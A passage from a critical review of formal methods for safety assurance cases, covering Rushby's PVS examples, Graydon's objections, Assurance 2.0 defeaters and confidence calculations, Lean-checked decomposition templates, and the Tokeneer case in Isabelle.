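Their historical example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. From these figures and the rule "armour the part with the most damage", a computer could prove that the fuselage needs armour more than the engines do. The measurements were accurate and the deduction would have been valid, but the figures came only from aircraft that had survived. Abraham Wald saw the mistake by asking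 which aircraft were missing from the data. He realized that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not returned, and recommended armouring the engines.

### A hazard missing from the list

In the control-system example, the reviewers approve a hazard analysis that lists H1, H2 and H3. Suppose that the real system has a fourth hazard: after maintenance, technicians can leave both protection systems switched off. Nobody has thought of it, so no symbol for it appears in the file. PVS proceeds as before:

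1. The reviewers have approved the hazard analysis, so the set of all hazards is H1, H2 and H3.
2. The system eliminates H1 and mitigates H2 and H3.
3. The set has no other members, so the system handles every hazard in it.
4. The claim is appropriate, so the system is safe.

Each step is valid, but the argument is unsound because its list of hazards omits the fourth. A plant without that hazard would have an identical file, so no program that reads only the file could tell the two plants apart.

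A partial correction can make the file worse. Suppose another team discovers the problem and adds an axiom that the set of all hazards includes H4, which is different from the other three. If nobody deletes the old list, the premises contradict each other, and PVS can prove that the system is safe without any evidence that it handles H4. A consistency check would expose this error because the missing hazard is now in the file.

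Stating explicitly that "all hazards have been identified" would not repair the argument, because Rushby's axiom already amounts to this. Rushby describes the usual support as a document showing that the analysts followed an accepted method, such as a checklist, but competent people can follow a good method and still miss a hazard. An author could add a rule that the method always finds every hazard, but the support for that rule would be the method's record on other systems, and trusting that record for a new system is still an inductive step.

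Recent work still leaves the uncertainty in the argument's premises. Bloomfield and Rushby put it in a side-claim, a stated condition under which the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. An author may support that side-claim with evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), which uses the theorem prover Isabelle, includes a sample GSN diagram in which "All hazards have been identified" is an assumption.

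Completeness can be a formal matter when the set in question has an exact definition. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a template for splitting a claim about a set S into claims about smaller sets X₁, X₂ and so on. The resulting argument is sound if

S ⊆ ⋃ᵢ Xᵢ

which means that every member of S is in at least one of the smaller sets. If S is the twenty floors that a lift serves, software can confirm that the argument covers all twenty. Hazards are different because, as Rushby says, there is no objective list of potential hazards to compare with the analysts' list.

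### The case for writing judgements down

The advocates reply that people should still make these judgements, and that formalization is meant to record them. Rushby, writing about hazard identification in 2010, said that formalization "cannot and should not aim to replace this judgement". With the judgements recorded, reviewers would know exactly which ones the conclusion depends on.

Rushby's best example is fault-tolerant systems, which engineers design to keep working when components fail. Many break down because a component fails in a way the designers did not assume. To prove that a system tolerates one faulty sensor, engineers must first define what a faulty sensor might do, such as go silent or send different readings to different computers. Rushby argues that engineers can leave such assumptions vague and their probabilities too optimistic in an informal argument, whereas a formal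 proof requires them to be precise.

Rushby also thinks that a deductive claim provokes better review than a hedged one. According to physics textbooks, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if something rigid encases the bar or someone is hammering one end flat. No list of such exceptions is certain to be complete, so an author could call the step inductive and admit that there may be others. Rushby objects that nobody can estimate how much doubt this leaves, because an author who knew anything about the missing exceptions would have added them. Rushby would rather the author list the known exceptions and declare that no others matter: "this is where we make our stand". Rushby admits that this is philosophical hubris, but it gives reviewers a definite statement to attack.

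These are good reasons to word claims precisely, but not all of them are reasons to use symbols. An English sentence in a GSN assumption node can state just as plainly that the hazard list is complete. The faulty sensor example is a stronger reason to use symbols, because a proof requires the definition, which a prose argument can omit.

Reviewers may not challenge a premise even when it is visible. Graydon notes that an author can turn a hasty generalization into a rule by asserting it. The rule that a system handles H2 and H3 together if it handles each separately could be such a mistake, and a theorem prover cannot check how the two hazards interact in the real world. In Rushby's demonstration, reviewers noticed the problem, and PVS then showed what depended on the rule.

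### Can reviewers judge premises in isolation?

Graydon argues that reviewers cannot judge premises in isolation. In one example, engineers measure execution times on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts a task. A reviewer who saw only those times might reject them, even if the argument later accounts for interruptions.

Suppose that a task takes at most 250 microseconds without interruptions and has to finish within 300, but more urgent tasks can delay it by up to 100. If the argument compares 250 with 300, its conclusion that the task always meets its deadline is false. Using the same premise about 250 microseconds but adding the delay gives 350, which correctly shows that the task can be late.

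Rushby's 2015 report offers a partial answer, in which reviewers check each step separately and also check that a claim has the same meaning in the step that establishes it and the step that uses it. In the example, a careful author would distinguish running time without interruptions from total time to finish. The faulty argument would then need an explicit rule that a task meets its deadline if its uninterrupted running time is short enough, and a reviewer should reject that rule. This works if the author has worded both claims carefully. It also requires reviewers to look beyond the premise itself. Rushby accepts a limited form of this elsewhere in the report, proposing that reviewers read each subclaim assuming the earlier ones in the same step are true. For example, "x/y is greater than 3" makes sense only if y is not zero.

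The adequacy of evidence is harder to judge in isolation, because how good the evidence must be depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. A fault tree good enough for the less severe hazard H3 might not be good enough for H2, which would be catastrophic. A reviewer can follow the arrows in a GSN or CAE diagram to see what a piece of evidence supports. Rushby's alternative, in the 2013 paper on logic and epistemology, is to remove or change a premise and watch the proof fail.

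Graydon objects that Rushby does not explain how this would work when an error is a matter of degree. Deleting the figure of 250 microseconds shows that the deadline claim depends on it, but not whether a true figure of 260 would matter. A reviewer could enter 260 and rerun the proof, but would still have to judge which errors are plausible enough to try. Graydon suggests an experiment in which volunteers assess evidence by different methods and researchers compare how fast they work and how closely they agree. Wide disagreement would show that some volunteers were wrong, but they could also agree closely and all be wrong.

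### Logic and an empirical bet

A successful proof does not show that its premises are true, and faster theorem provers will not change this. Advocates of formalization build this limit into their own methods. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a draft safety case for an AI system at a company called RobotCorp. According to the paper, the strongest result expected from analysing the draft is that the top claim follows if the assumptions are true, the side-claims hold, the evidence is satisfactory and the draft's authors have dealt with the defeaters.

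Proof checking can still be useful even though it cannot find these errors. Whether it is worth using depends on how often safety arguments contain formal errors, how often reviewers miss them, and how formalization affects reviewers' chances of finding other errors.

A hypothetical example shows how much the benefit of formalization depends on these rates. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 20 of 1,000 safety cases, 19 because of a false premise and one because of an invalid step. A perfect checker would directly prevent one of those mistakes. If the symbols also caused reviewers to miss false premises in two more cases, formalization would cause more mistakes than it prevented. But if ten of the 20 mistakes came from invalid steps, the checker would prevent ten mistakes while the symbols added two. The checker could also be worthwhile in the first situation if it saved reviewers enough time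 to find several of the 19 false premises.

Graydon doubts that formal errors are common enough to justify the cost of formalization, and bases this on the kinds of error reviewers found in three safety arguments. Rushby suspects that invalid steps are easy to miss in a large case, but said in 2010 that he did not know whether flawed reasoning threatened real cases as well as small examples.

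## Combining deductive structure with human judgement of evidence

The most developed reply to this criticism is *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes assurance cases in which claims stay in ordinary sentences, every reasoning step is deductive, and people judge the evidence separately. Authors no longer have to translate the argument into formulas, as Rushby did with Holloway's example. An Assurance 2.0 argument is formal in two of Graydon's three senses, because it has a fixed syntax and deductive steps, but it doesn't use symbols.

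Philosophers call this style natural language deductivism. The name began as a criticism, but Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it "with pride". They accept that the premises of a safety case are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too. But they object to any step whose subclaims merely suggest the claim above them, because such a step must be missing something, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

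### An argument built from five kinds of step

Authors of GSN and CAE diagrams can give a reasoning step any shape they like. Assurance 2.0 limits them to five kinds of step, which it calls blocks:

| Block | What the author does |
|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into claims about parts, hazards or periods of time |
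| Calculation | Works out a value in the claim from values in the subclaims |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what someone measured |

The computer task from the previous section can serve as an example. It runs for at most 250 microseconds, and more urgent tasks can delay it by up to 100. Suppose that the task shuts down a plant after an alarm, and its engineers want to claim that the controller reacts in time. They could argue as follows:

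1. Concretion makes the claim precise: the task finishes within 400 microseconds of an alarm. This step needs a side-claim that 400 microseconds is soon enough for this plant.
2. Calculation supports the precise claim with two subclaims, that the task runs for at most 250 microseconds and that interruptions add at most 100. The total is 350. The side-claim is that nothing else delays the task.
3. Decomposition splits the claim about 250 microseconds into one claim for normal operation and one for start-up. The side-claim is that the controller has no other mode and cannot change mode while the task is running.
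4. Substitution supports "the task never takes more than 250 microseconds in normal operation" with "no test in normal operation took more than 250 microseconds". The side-claim is that the tests included the slowest case that can occur and used the same processor as the plant.
5. Evidence incorporation connects the claim about the tests to the test log.

The engineers would support the claims about start-up and interruptions in the same way. They would also write a justification for each step, explaining why the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above.

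Logically, a side-claim is another subclaim. If W is the side-claim, S the subclaims and C the claim above them, then "if W, then S implies C" is equivalent to "W and S together imply C". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep side-claims separate because most of the remaining doubt is often about these conditions. That is true of the fourth step here. Without its side-claim, the step would be the inference from "no test took longer" to "it never takes longer" that Graydon criticized. Adding the side-claim makes the step valid, but somebody has to show that the tests included the slowest possible case, which may be harder than everything else in the argument.

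Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to assemble most of a case from "theories" instead of writing every step from scratch. These theories cover standard subjects, such as a type of testing, and resemble the reusable patterns that Rushby proposed in 2010. An engineer who used a theory would only have to show that it applies to the system.

### What the software checks

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a tool to support the method, Clarissa/ASCE, with colleagues at Adelard, Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas. The tool checks that the argument forms one connected graph with a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another case or a doubt that the authors have explicitly accepted. Because each step has the form "all of these together imply that", an argument that passes these checks is valid.

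The tool does not interpret the sentences, so people have to judge whether the subclaims guarantee the claim. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the validity check also considers only whether evidence is present, not how good it is, and the tool assumes that each step is sound until someone objects. So a case that nobody has reviewed can get the same result as one that has survived hostile questioning.

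This check is weaker than the one in Rushby's 2010 example, where PVS could detect that a probability of one in 100,000 did not meet a limit of one in a million. Clarissa/ASCE treats each claim as a single unit, so it would not detect an error if someone changed the delay in the second step from 100 microseconds to 200, even though the total of 450 would then exceed the deadline. Bloomfield and Rushby want other software to do such calculations and the results to be added to the case as evidence.

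Some of this checking might still be done another way. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes using a language model to translate claims into a structured vocabulary and a logic program to then check them for consistency. The translation could introduce mistakes, just as a human translation into PVS could.

### Doubts, defeaters and indefeasible confidence

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision to accept the case. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* (Rushby, 2017) explains the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She had a reason for her belief, but it would no longer have held if she had learned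 that the clock had stopped. An engineer in her position should first look for evidence that the clock is running.

The standard does not require engineers to remove every doubt. They have to identify the doubts that remain and be confident that none would change the decision. In Assurance 2.0 a reviewer records a doubt as a defeater, a node that can point to any other node in the argument. Suppose that a reviewer of the shutdown case suspects that the tests used a faster processor than the plant's:

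1. The reviewer attaches the suspicion to the side-claim in the fourth step. The tool marks the side-claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.
2. The engineers investigate and record what they find in a small argument beneath the defeater.
3. If purchase records show that the processors are identical, the defeater is refuted and the claims above regain their support. The exchange stays in the file, where it may answer the same question from a later reviewer.
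4. If the processors differ, the defeater is sustained, and the engineers have to repeat the tests or change the argument.

Engineers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Small risks can add up, so they have to count them. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

When a claim is refuted, software has to mark the claim it supports as unsupported, not false. Suppose a new test takes 260 microseconds, refuting the claim that the task never takes more than 250. The controller can still meet its deadline, since 260 plus 100 is only 360. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that calling the claim about the deadline false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, one of the eight formal fallacies on Damer's list.

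Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, since an unnoticed defeater threatens an argument much as an unnoticed hazard threatens a system. The comparison also shows a limit of the method, because nobody has a complete list of possible defeaters. "No credible doubt remains" is therefore a judgement of the same kind as "we have identified all hazards", and the people who make it may have failed to think of the doubt that matters.

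### Weighing evidence

It is natural to accept a claim once the evidence has made it probable enough. But a claim may have been probable before anyone collected the evidence. The measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend come from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy, and compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One of them, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

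(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true, 0 for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose software would pass a test with probability 0.95 if it never exceeded its time limit and 0.90 if it sometimes did. The score for passing is then 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If software that sometimes exceeded the limit would pass with probability only 0.05, the score is 0.90/1.00, or 0.90.

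An engineer who looked only at the final probability could miss this difference, because the probability can be high after either test. If the engineer was already 90% confident in the software, passing the weak test would raise that to 90.5%, and passing the strong one would raise it to 99.4%.

The question about false claims addresses one of Graydon's main concerns. An engineer who enters a worst-case execution time based on ordinary unit tests has to ask how often those tests would pass if some rare input made the task too slow. They would probably pass nearly always, so they are weak evidence. The engineer learns this by estimating one of the numbers in the formula, not from the formula's result, and in most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would rather people thought in terms of "low", "medium" and "high" than calculated a score.

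Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which decides whether the result of a test is correct. Engineers have seemingly strong evidence that the oracle is reliable, because they validated it thoroughly on the previous version of a system. Somebody then asks whether the requirements have changed since, and learns that they have changed slightly. The old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence a score of zero unless the engineers can learn more about those changes.

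Numbers can help when several uncertainties interact. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small probability model in which the specification, the software and the test oracle could each be wrong. In the model, correct software passed its tests 98.53% of the time, but incorrect software also passed 33.07% of the time. If engineers tested only software whose specification was easy to test against, the figures became 99.45% and 13.33%. This raises the weight of a passed test from 0.50 to 0.76 on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, which suggests that engineers should improve the specification before running more tests. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they plucked the input probabilities "from the air", so the model illustrates a way to explore the problem but doesn't measure the reliability of any real test.

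The measures also give a reason to prefer varied evidence. After one successful set of tests, a second success is unsurprising whether or not the software is correct, so it adds little. A good result from a different method, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it, can add more.

People may not be able to supply good probabilities. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more recent interpretation, that people were judging how strongly the description supported each claim, which they do well. Even if this is right, being able to compare the weight of evidence in a short description of a person doesn't mean that engineers can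 estimate how often faulty software would pass a test.

The description of Linda supports "bank teller and feminist" as a whole but gives no reason to think that she works in a bank. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part of a compound claim.

### How doubt adds up

Once people have judged the premises, a valid argument limits how much doubt can reach the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, so

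P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "sum of doubts". Fifty premises with a probability of 0.99 each have a total doubt of 0.50, so they guarantee only 0.50 for the conclusion. If the premises are independent, the probability that all fifty are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To guarantee 0.99 for the conclusion, the premises would need an average probability of 0.9998.

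These figures are lower limits. The conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, as with the task that took 260 microseconds. The doubts may also overlap, because one incompetent test team could be the reason for doubting ten premises. But a proof cannot rule out the worst case, and its validity adds no trust beyond what the premises deserve.

If there is also a 1% chance that the argument contains an invalid step, the guarantee falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and a perfect proof checker would restore only that 0.01.

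### Can anyone calculate confidence in a whole case?

Researchers have tried to go beyond such limits by calculating how much confidence a whole argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five used Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories that represent disbelief or ignorance separately from belief, and one used weighted averages.

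For each of twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the purpose. Rushby and, later, Bloomfield and Rushby report that all twelve failed, which overstates the finding.

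In one altered example, an argument had good evidence for 20 of 21 hazards and almost worthless evidence for the other. The method still rated support for the safety claim at 0.765, compared with 0.801 when the evidence for every hazard was good. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, and the rating fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor what the engineers knew about it had changed.

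Another method included confidence that the list of hazards was complete as an input. When Graydon and Holloway cut that confidence from 85% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%. Under this method, someone who had almost no confidence in the list would still be fairly confident that the system was safe.

Rushby argues that the methods fail because they treat a case as a collection of evidence and are "blind to the logical content of the argument". If safety requires the system to handle every hazard, strong evidence about 20 hazards cannot make up for the lack of evidence about another. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers therefore decide first whether the argument is sound. Confidence is calculated only for sound arguments, which would exclude the one with the bad evidence.

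This is a good answer to the altered examples, but it relies on reviewers to reject the weak claim. It also does not supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted researchers to test whether different people get similar results from a method, whether different acceptable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

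Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a case by multiplying the confidences of its subclaims or adding up their doubts, but in August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use. Both methods give lower confidence as an argument grows, and deleting a branch along with its evidence can raise the result. Adding up the doubts still gives a correct lower limit on confidence, but that limit is a poor estimate of how convincing a case is.

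Their replacement depends on why a step has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|
| Unknown, so the doubts are added | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all needed | 0.61 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the possible situations | 0.85 |
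| One covers everything that the others cover | 0.90 |
| Each independently supports the same claim | 0.997 |

The 0.76 figure also uses estimates of how likely each subclaim is if the earlier ones are true. The last row might describe three different ways of showing that a program contains no unreachable code. The claim is then in doubt only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.003.

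The range from 0.55 to 0.997 shows how much the result depends on a human decision about the kind of argument. The averaging rule seems especially easy to misuse. If engineers are 95% confident that the system handles one hazard and 50% confident that it handles another, the rule gives 72.5%. That figure could be reasonable for a single emergency that is equally likely to involve either hazard, but the probability that the system handles both cannot be more than 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that reviewers should have rejected the weaker subclaim before anyone calculated an average.

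A more formal attempt, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), assigns a numerical meaning to every element of a GSN diagram. The semantics is compositional because confidence in the whole argument follows from confidence in its parts and in the links between them. It uses subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It also attaches opinions to each link about how far the truth or falsity of the supporting claim settles the claim above. The rule for combining opinions depends on whether a step needs all of its subclaims, needs any one of them, or combines several sources of evidence for one claim.

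Herd and colleagues demonstrated this on one small argument. When they assigned complete belief to all the evidence, the top claim had a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. The uncertainty came from the links, each of which they had assigned a belief of 0.95. With weaker evidence, the top claim had 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

They chose all of these inputs themselves, so the example shows that the calculation can run from evidence to top claim, but not that its results are trustworthy. They also treat each premise as necessary, so disbelief in a premise becomes disbelief in the conclusion. They call this conservative, but it would count against the controller that still meets its deadline at 260 microseconds. Their rules for combining claims assume independent evidence, and they acknowledge that real evidence often isn't independent, for instance when several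 results come from the same dataset.

### An answer to Graydon, or a concession?

Assurance 2.0 concedes Graydon's central point. Its software cannot determine whether a word has changed its meaning, whether the evidence is good enough or whether the list of hazards is complete, so it leaves those judgements to people.

The method answers Graydon's worry about readers, because a manager or a mechanical engineer can read the claims without learning symbolic logic, although they still have to learn the blocks. It also directs attention to the faults Graydon considers common. Side-claims prompt reviewers to check completeness at the step where it matters, and the question about false claims exposes weak tests. These features help only if reviewers use them well. *Understanding* (April 2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge, concludes that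 Assurance 2.0 still needs ways for people to show that they grasp a case.

None of this shows that Assurance 2.0 leads to better decisions. Engineers have to write more than they would for an ordinary GSN diagram, and the extra work could take time away from studying the system. Rushby warned in 2017 that cases written from scratch for one system were likely to be unreliable because too few people challenge them. Reusable theories might help, since many experts could examine each one, but a mistake they all missed would spread to every case that used the theory.

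Side-claims and defeaters do not depend on deductive logic or special software, so engineers could add them to an existing GSN diagram. Researchers could therefore give reviewers the same flawed argument with and without side-claims and count how many of the flaws they find. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the best ways to raise, investigate and manage defeaters still need evaluation.

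## What tool builders' demonstrations have shown

Most people who propose a way of formalizing assurance arguments also build a tool and try it on an example. Graydon surveyed these proposals in 2015 to find out what evidence they had produced, searching four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar) for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". Some searches returned very long lists, such as the 40,283 results on Springer Link for the second phrase, and Graydon looked at only the first sixty results in each of those. Screening titles and abstracts left 72 papers, and reading the full texts left 20. One person made all the selections, so the survey may have missed some proposals. Graydon intended it as a list of the kinds of proposal that existed, not as a statistical sample.

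Six of the 20 papers stated or implied that mechanical checking justifies more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Only one of the papers that would put an argument's content into symbolic logic tried to show that the errors a checker can find are a real problem. Graydon rejected its evidence because the errors it cited were not formal ones. Rushby was the only surveyed researcher to describe the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing. Nobody had run the comparison that could have settled whether formalization works, so the lack of evidence does not show that it fails.

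### Three early proposals

Brunel and Cazin, a team in the survey, wrote a safety argument for an unmanned aircraft in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "until". They turned the claim that the "detect and avoid" function is correct into a formula about the aircraft's distance from an obstacle. Roughly, if the distance falls below a minimum, it must not reach zero before it rises above the minimum again. Software can test whether other formulas imply this one. But an aircraft that missed an airliner by a metre would satisfy the formula, so a person still has to decide whether it defines "correct" properly. Brunel and Cazin said they had addressed the need for a clear and convincing argument. Graydon found no evidence in their paper that the formulas were clear, or that informal arguments are often invalid.

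Haley and colleagues divided a security argument into two parts. The outer part is a short proof in symbolic logic that the system meets a security requirement. The inner part defends the proof's premises in words, using a version of Toulmin's model. In their example, one premise is that anyone who provides human resources credentials belongs to the human resources department. The inner argument supports this premise with the claim that honest administrators hand out the credentials in person, and it includes a possible rebuttal, that a member of the department is dishonest. The proof consists of half a dozen routine steps, and the weakness an attacker might exploit appears only in the inner argument.

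Some of Haley's industrial partners saw no use for the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner ones. Haley and colleagues replied that the outer argument supplies the assumptions the inner ones have to test. Graydon observes that they did not explain why the outer argument had to be formal to do this.

Basir, Denney and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, generating GSN diagrams from finished proofs about software. In 2009 they hoped to produce a comprehensive safety case for a program. By 2012 the tool generated only the fragments arguing that the code matched its specification, and engineers wrote the rest by hand. The team had also found that converting a proof directly into a diagram gave readers too much detail. This is one of the more informative results in the survey because the builders reported the limits of their method.

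### A formal rule that was wrong

Denney and Pai, joined by Whiteside in one of two papers, wrote the syntax of GSN as mathematics so that software could fill in standard argument patterns and check the resulting diagrams. Both papers include this rule:

(n → m) ∧ [l(n) = g] ⇒ l(m) ∈ {s, e, a, j, c}

Under this rule, an arrow from a goal may lead only to a strategy, a piece of evidence, an assumption, a justification or a context, so no goal may rest directly on another goal. As Graydon points out, GSN explicitly allows one goal to rest directly on another. A tool that enforced the rule would reject correct diagrams, and authors would have to add a strategy node to each of them.

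The mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. The formula correctly expresses the team's written rule, "goals cannot connect to other goals", but that rule is not part of GSN, so a reader has to compare the formula with the GSN standard to find the mistake. Denney and Pai expected their method to save effort and let engineers concentrate on the subject matter. They offered no direct evidence that it saved effort, or that authors often make syntax errors when they fill in patterns by hand.

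### Templates that are valid under a condition

In 2020, Torin Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed a more limited approach. They considered it unrealistic to formalize a whole case, because engineers would find the result too hard to write and understand. They formalized only the steps that divide a claim into smaller claims. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, explain the scheme. Every claim must have the form

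∀x ∈ X, P(x)

which means that everything in the set X has the property P. An author can then divide the claim in either of two ways:

- Property decomposition keeps the set and replaces P with several simpler properties. The step is valid if anything in X that has all the simpler properties must also have P.
- Domain decomposition keeps the property and replaces X with several smaller sets. The step is valid if every member of X is in at least one of them.

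A drug infusion pump can illustrate domain decomposition:

1. The claim is that the pump stops the flow of the drug after every alarm. The set S contains four alarms: low battery, empty reservoir, air in the line and blocked line.
2. The author divides S into X₁, containing low battery and empty reservoir, and X₂, containing air in the line.
3. The template produces two subclaims, one for each smaller set.
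4. Software tests whether S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂. The test fails because the blocked line is in neither set.

Both subclaims may be true and well supported, so a reviewer who judged them one at a time could miss the error. But the test compares the smaller sets only with S, so it would not reveal that the pump needs a fifth alarm.

*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) prints the condition for this template backwards, as ⋃ᵢ Xᵢ ⊆ S. The faulty division of the alarms satisfies that version, because all three alarms in the smaller sets belong to S. The paper reports formalizing the template in Lean, a theorem prover. Lean could not have proved the template valid under the reversed condition, since the pump is a counterexample. The error is therefore probably in the written explanation, which is what most readers rely on. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* states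 the condition correctly.

### Checking completed templates in Lean

Authors can still fill in a valid template badly. In *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues concede that completed templates "remain error-prone" and need manual review. In 2021, they addressed this by having Lean check each completed template against a model of the system.

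Murphy and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a vending machine. The user draws the machine as a diagram of states and the events that connect them, and the tool translates the diagram into Lean. The user then chooses claims from a catalogue of about 30 patterns, such as "if Q happens, P must happen first", without having to write Lean code. The top claim is that the machine restarts only after a customer has paid. The user divides it into smaller claims about the order of paying, serving and restarting. The tool searches a library of proved results for a proof that the smaller claims imply the top claim, and returns a complete or partial proof.

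One result in the library shows how subtle the errors can be. Suppose an engineer wants to establish that payment must come before serving, and supports this with the subclaim that the machine serves nothing before payment. A machine that gave away drinks could satisfy the subclaim if the customer never paid, because there would be no payment for the serving to come before. The library therefore requires a second subclaim, that payment takes place. A reviewer could easily overlook this because the original claim and the first subclaim sound identical. The example makes Rushby's worry about invisible gaps more concrete, though it comes from the logic of the patterns and not from a mistake in an actual safety case.

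Viger and colleagues then applied the method to two safety case studies from the literature. A later version of their framework, ForeMoSt, extended the work to large models and other types of model. The team says these studies demonstrate that engineers can apply the method and use it to validate and add to published arguments. Starting from existing arguments is better than inventing them. But "validated" means that Lean confirmed a step after an expert had expressed it in the required form, not that the method found an error the original reviewers had missed.

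The Toronto group's argument that such a tool is needed is also weaker than it looks. Murphy and colleagues cite Rushby's 2015 report for the claim that manual review is unreliable, but the report does not measure how often engineers miss an invalid step.

The templates also show how much they leave to people. In one example, engineers want to show that whenever an alarm occurs in a model, the model eventually reaches a safe state. They write this as

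G(Alarm ⇒ F(Safe))

where G means "always" and F means "eventually", and run a model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviours of the model for violations. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, the template divides the claim into three: the formula expresses the intended property, the model checker found no violation, and a successful run shows that there are none. The program's output supports only the second. Expert opinion supports the other two. In *PLACIDUS*, the top claim is about a hypothetical system instead of a model, so the template adds a fourth subclaim, that the model represents the system. The example leaves that one undeveloped.

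### A million cases at once

In later work, the group argues for formalization on different grounds. A manufacturer may sell many variants of a device, and a range with n optional features can include up to 2ⁿ products. Twenty features would allow more than a million products, too many to write a separate safety case for each.

Murphy and colleagues proposed in 2024 that engineers should build one case for the whole range and derive the case for any product from it. This requires every analysis to work on the range as a whole. If f is an analysis of one product and f↑ is the version for the range, then for every permitted combination of features c,

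f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)

Here x is the range and the bar means "keep only what belongs to the product with features c". Analysing the range and then selecting a product must give the same result as selecting the product and then analysing it. The team used Lean to prove that cases built this way inherit the validity of the templates. In 2025, they added a method for tracing the effects of a design change that lets software mark which parts of the case need revision, and for which products.

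The tool builders demonstrated both methods on a range of medical devices, which shows that the approach is feasible but not that it makes any assurance case more trustworthy. Still, the benefit does not depend on formal fallacies being common, because even a team that never made an invalid inference would need software to keep track of a million related arguments.

### The Tokeneer security case

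In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) put the SACM format inside the theorem prover Isabelle so that a single file could hold claims in English, formal definitions and proofs. Their example is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area by checking a visitor's card and fingerprint.

They staged an error to show how the tool checks consistency. When they tried to link Claim_A to a nonexistent Claim_B, Isabelle reported the missing claim and a second error where the text referred to the failed link. After any edit, Isabelle also rechecks everything that depends on the edited item, which should help engineers keep a case up to date. But these are checks on references, and simpler software could perform them too. They do not test whether one claim follows from another, and a reference to the wrong claim will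 pass as long as that claim exists. The paper's own prose contains such a slip, using the label TIS-SFR1-C4 both for the claim that the formal requirement holds and for one of the claims that people have to validate.

The proof concerns one of Tokeneer's six security requirements. Under this requirement, the system may unlock the door only if either the visitor's card carries a valid authorization certificate, or it carries three other valid certificates and the visitor's fingerprint matches, or a guard presents an administrator's card. The theorem proved in Isabelle covers the first two cases: if the visitor entry procedure unlocks a locked door, the visitor has the authorization certificate or has passed the other checks.

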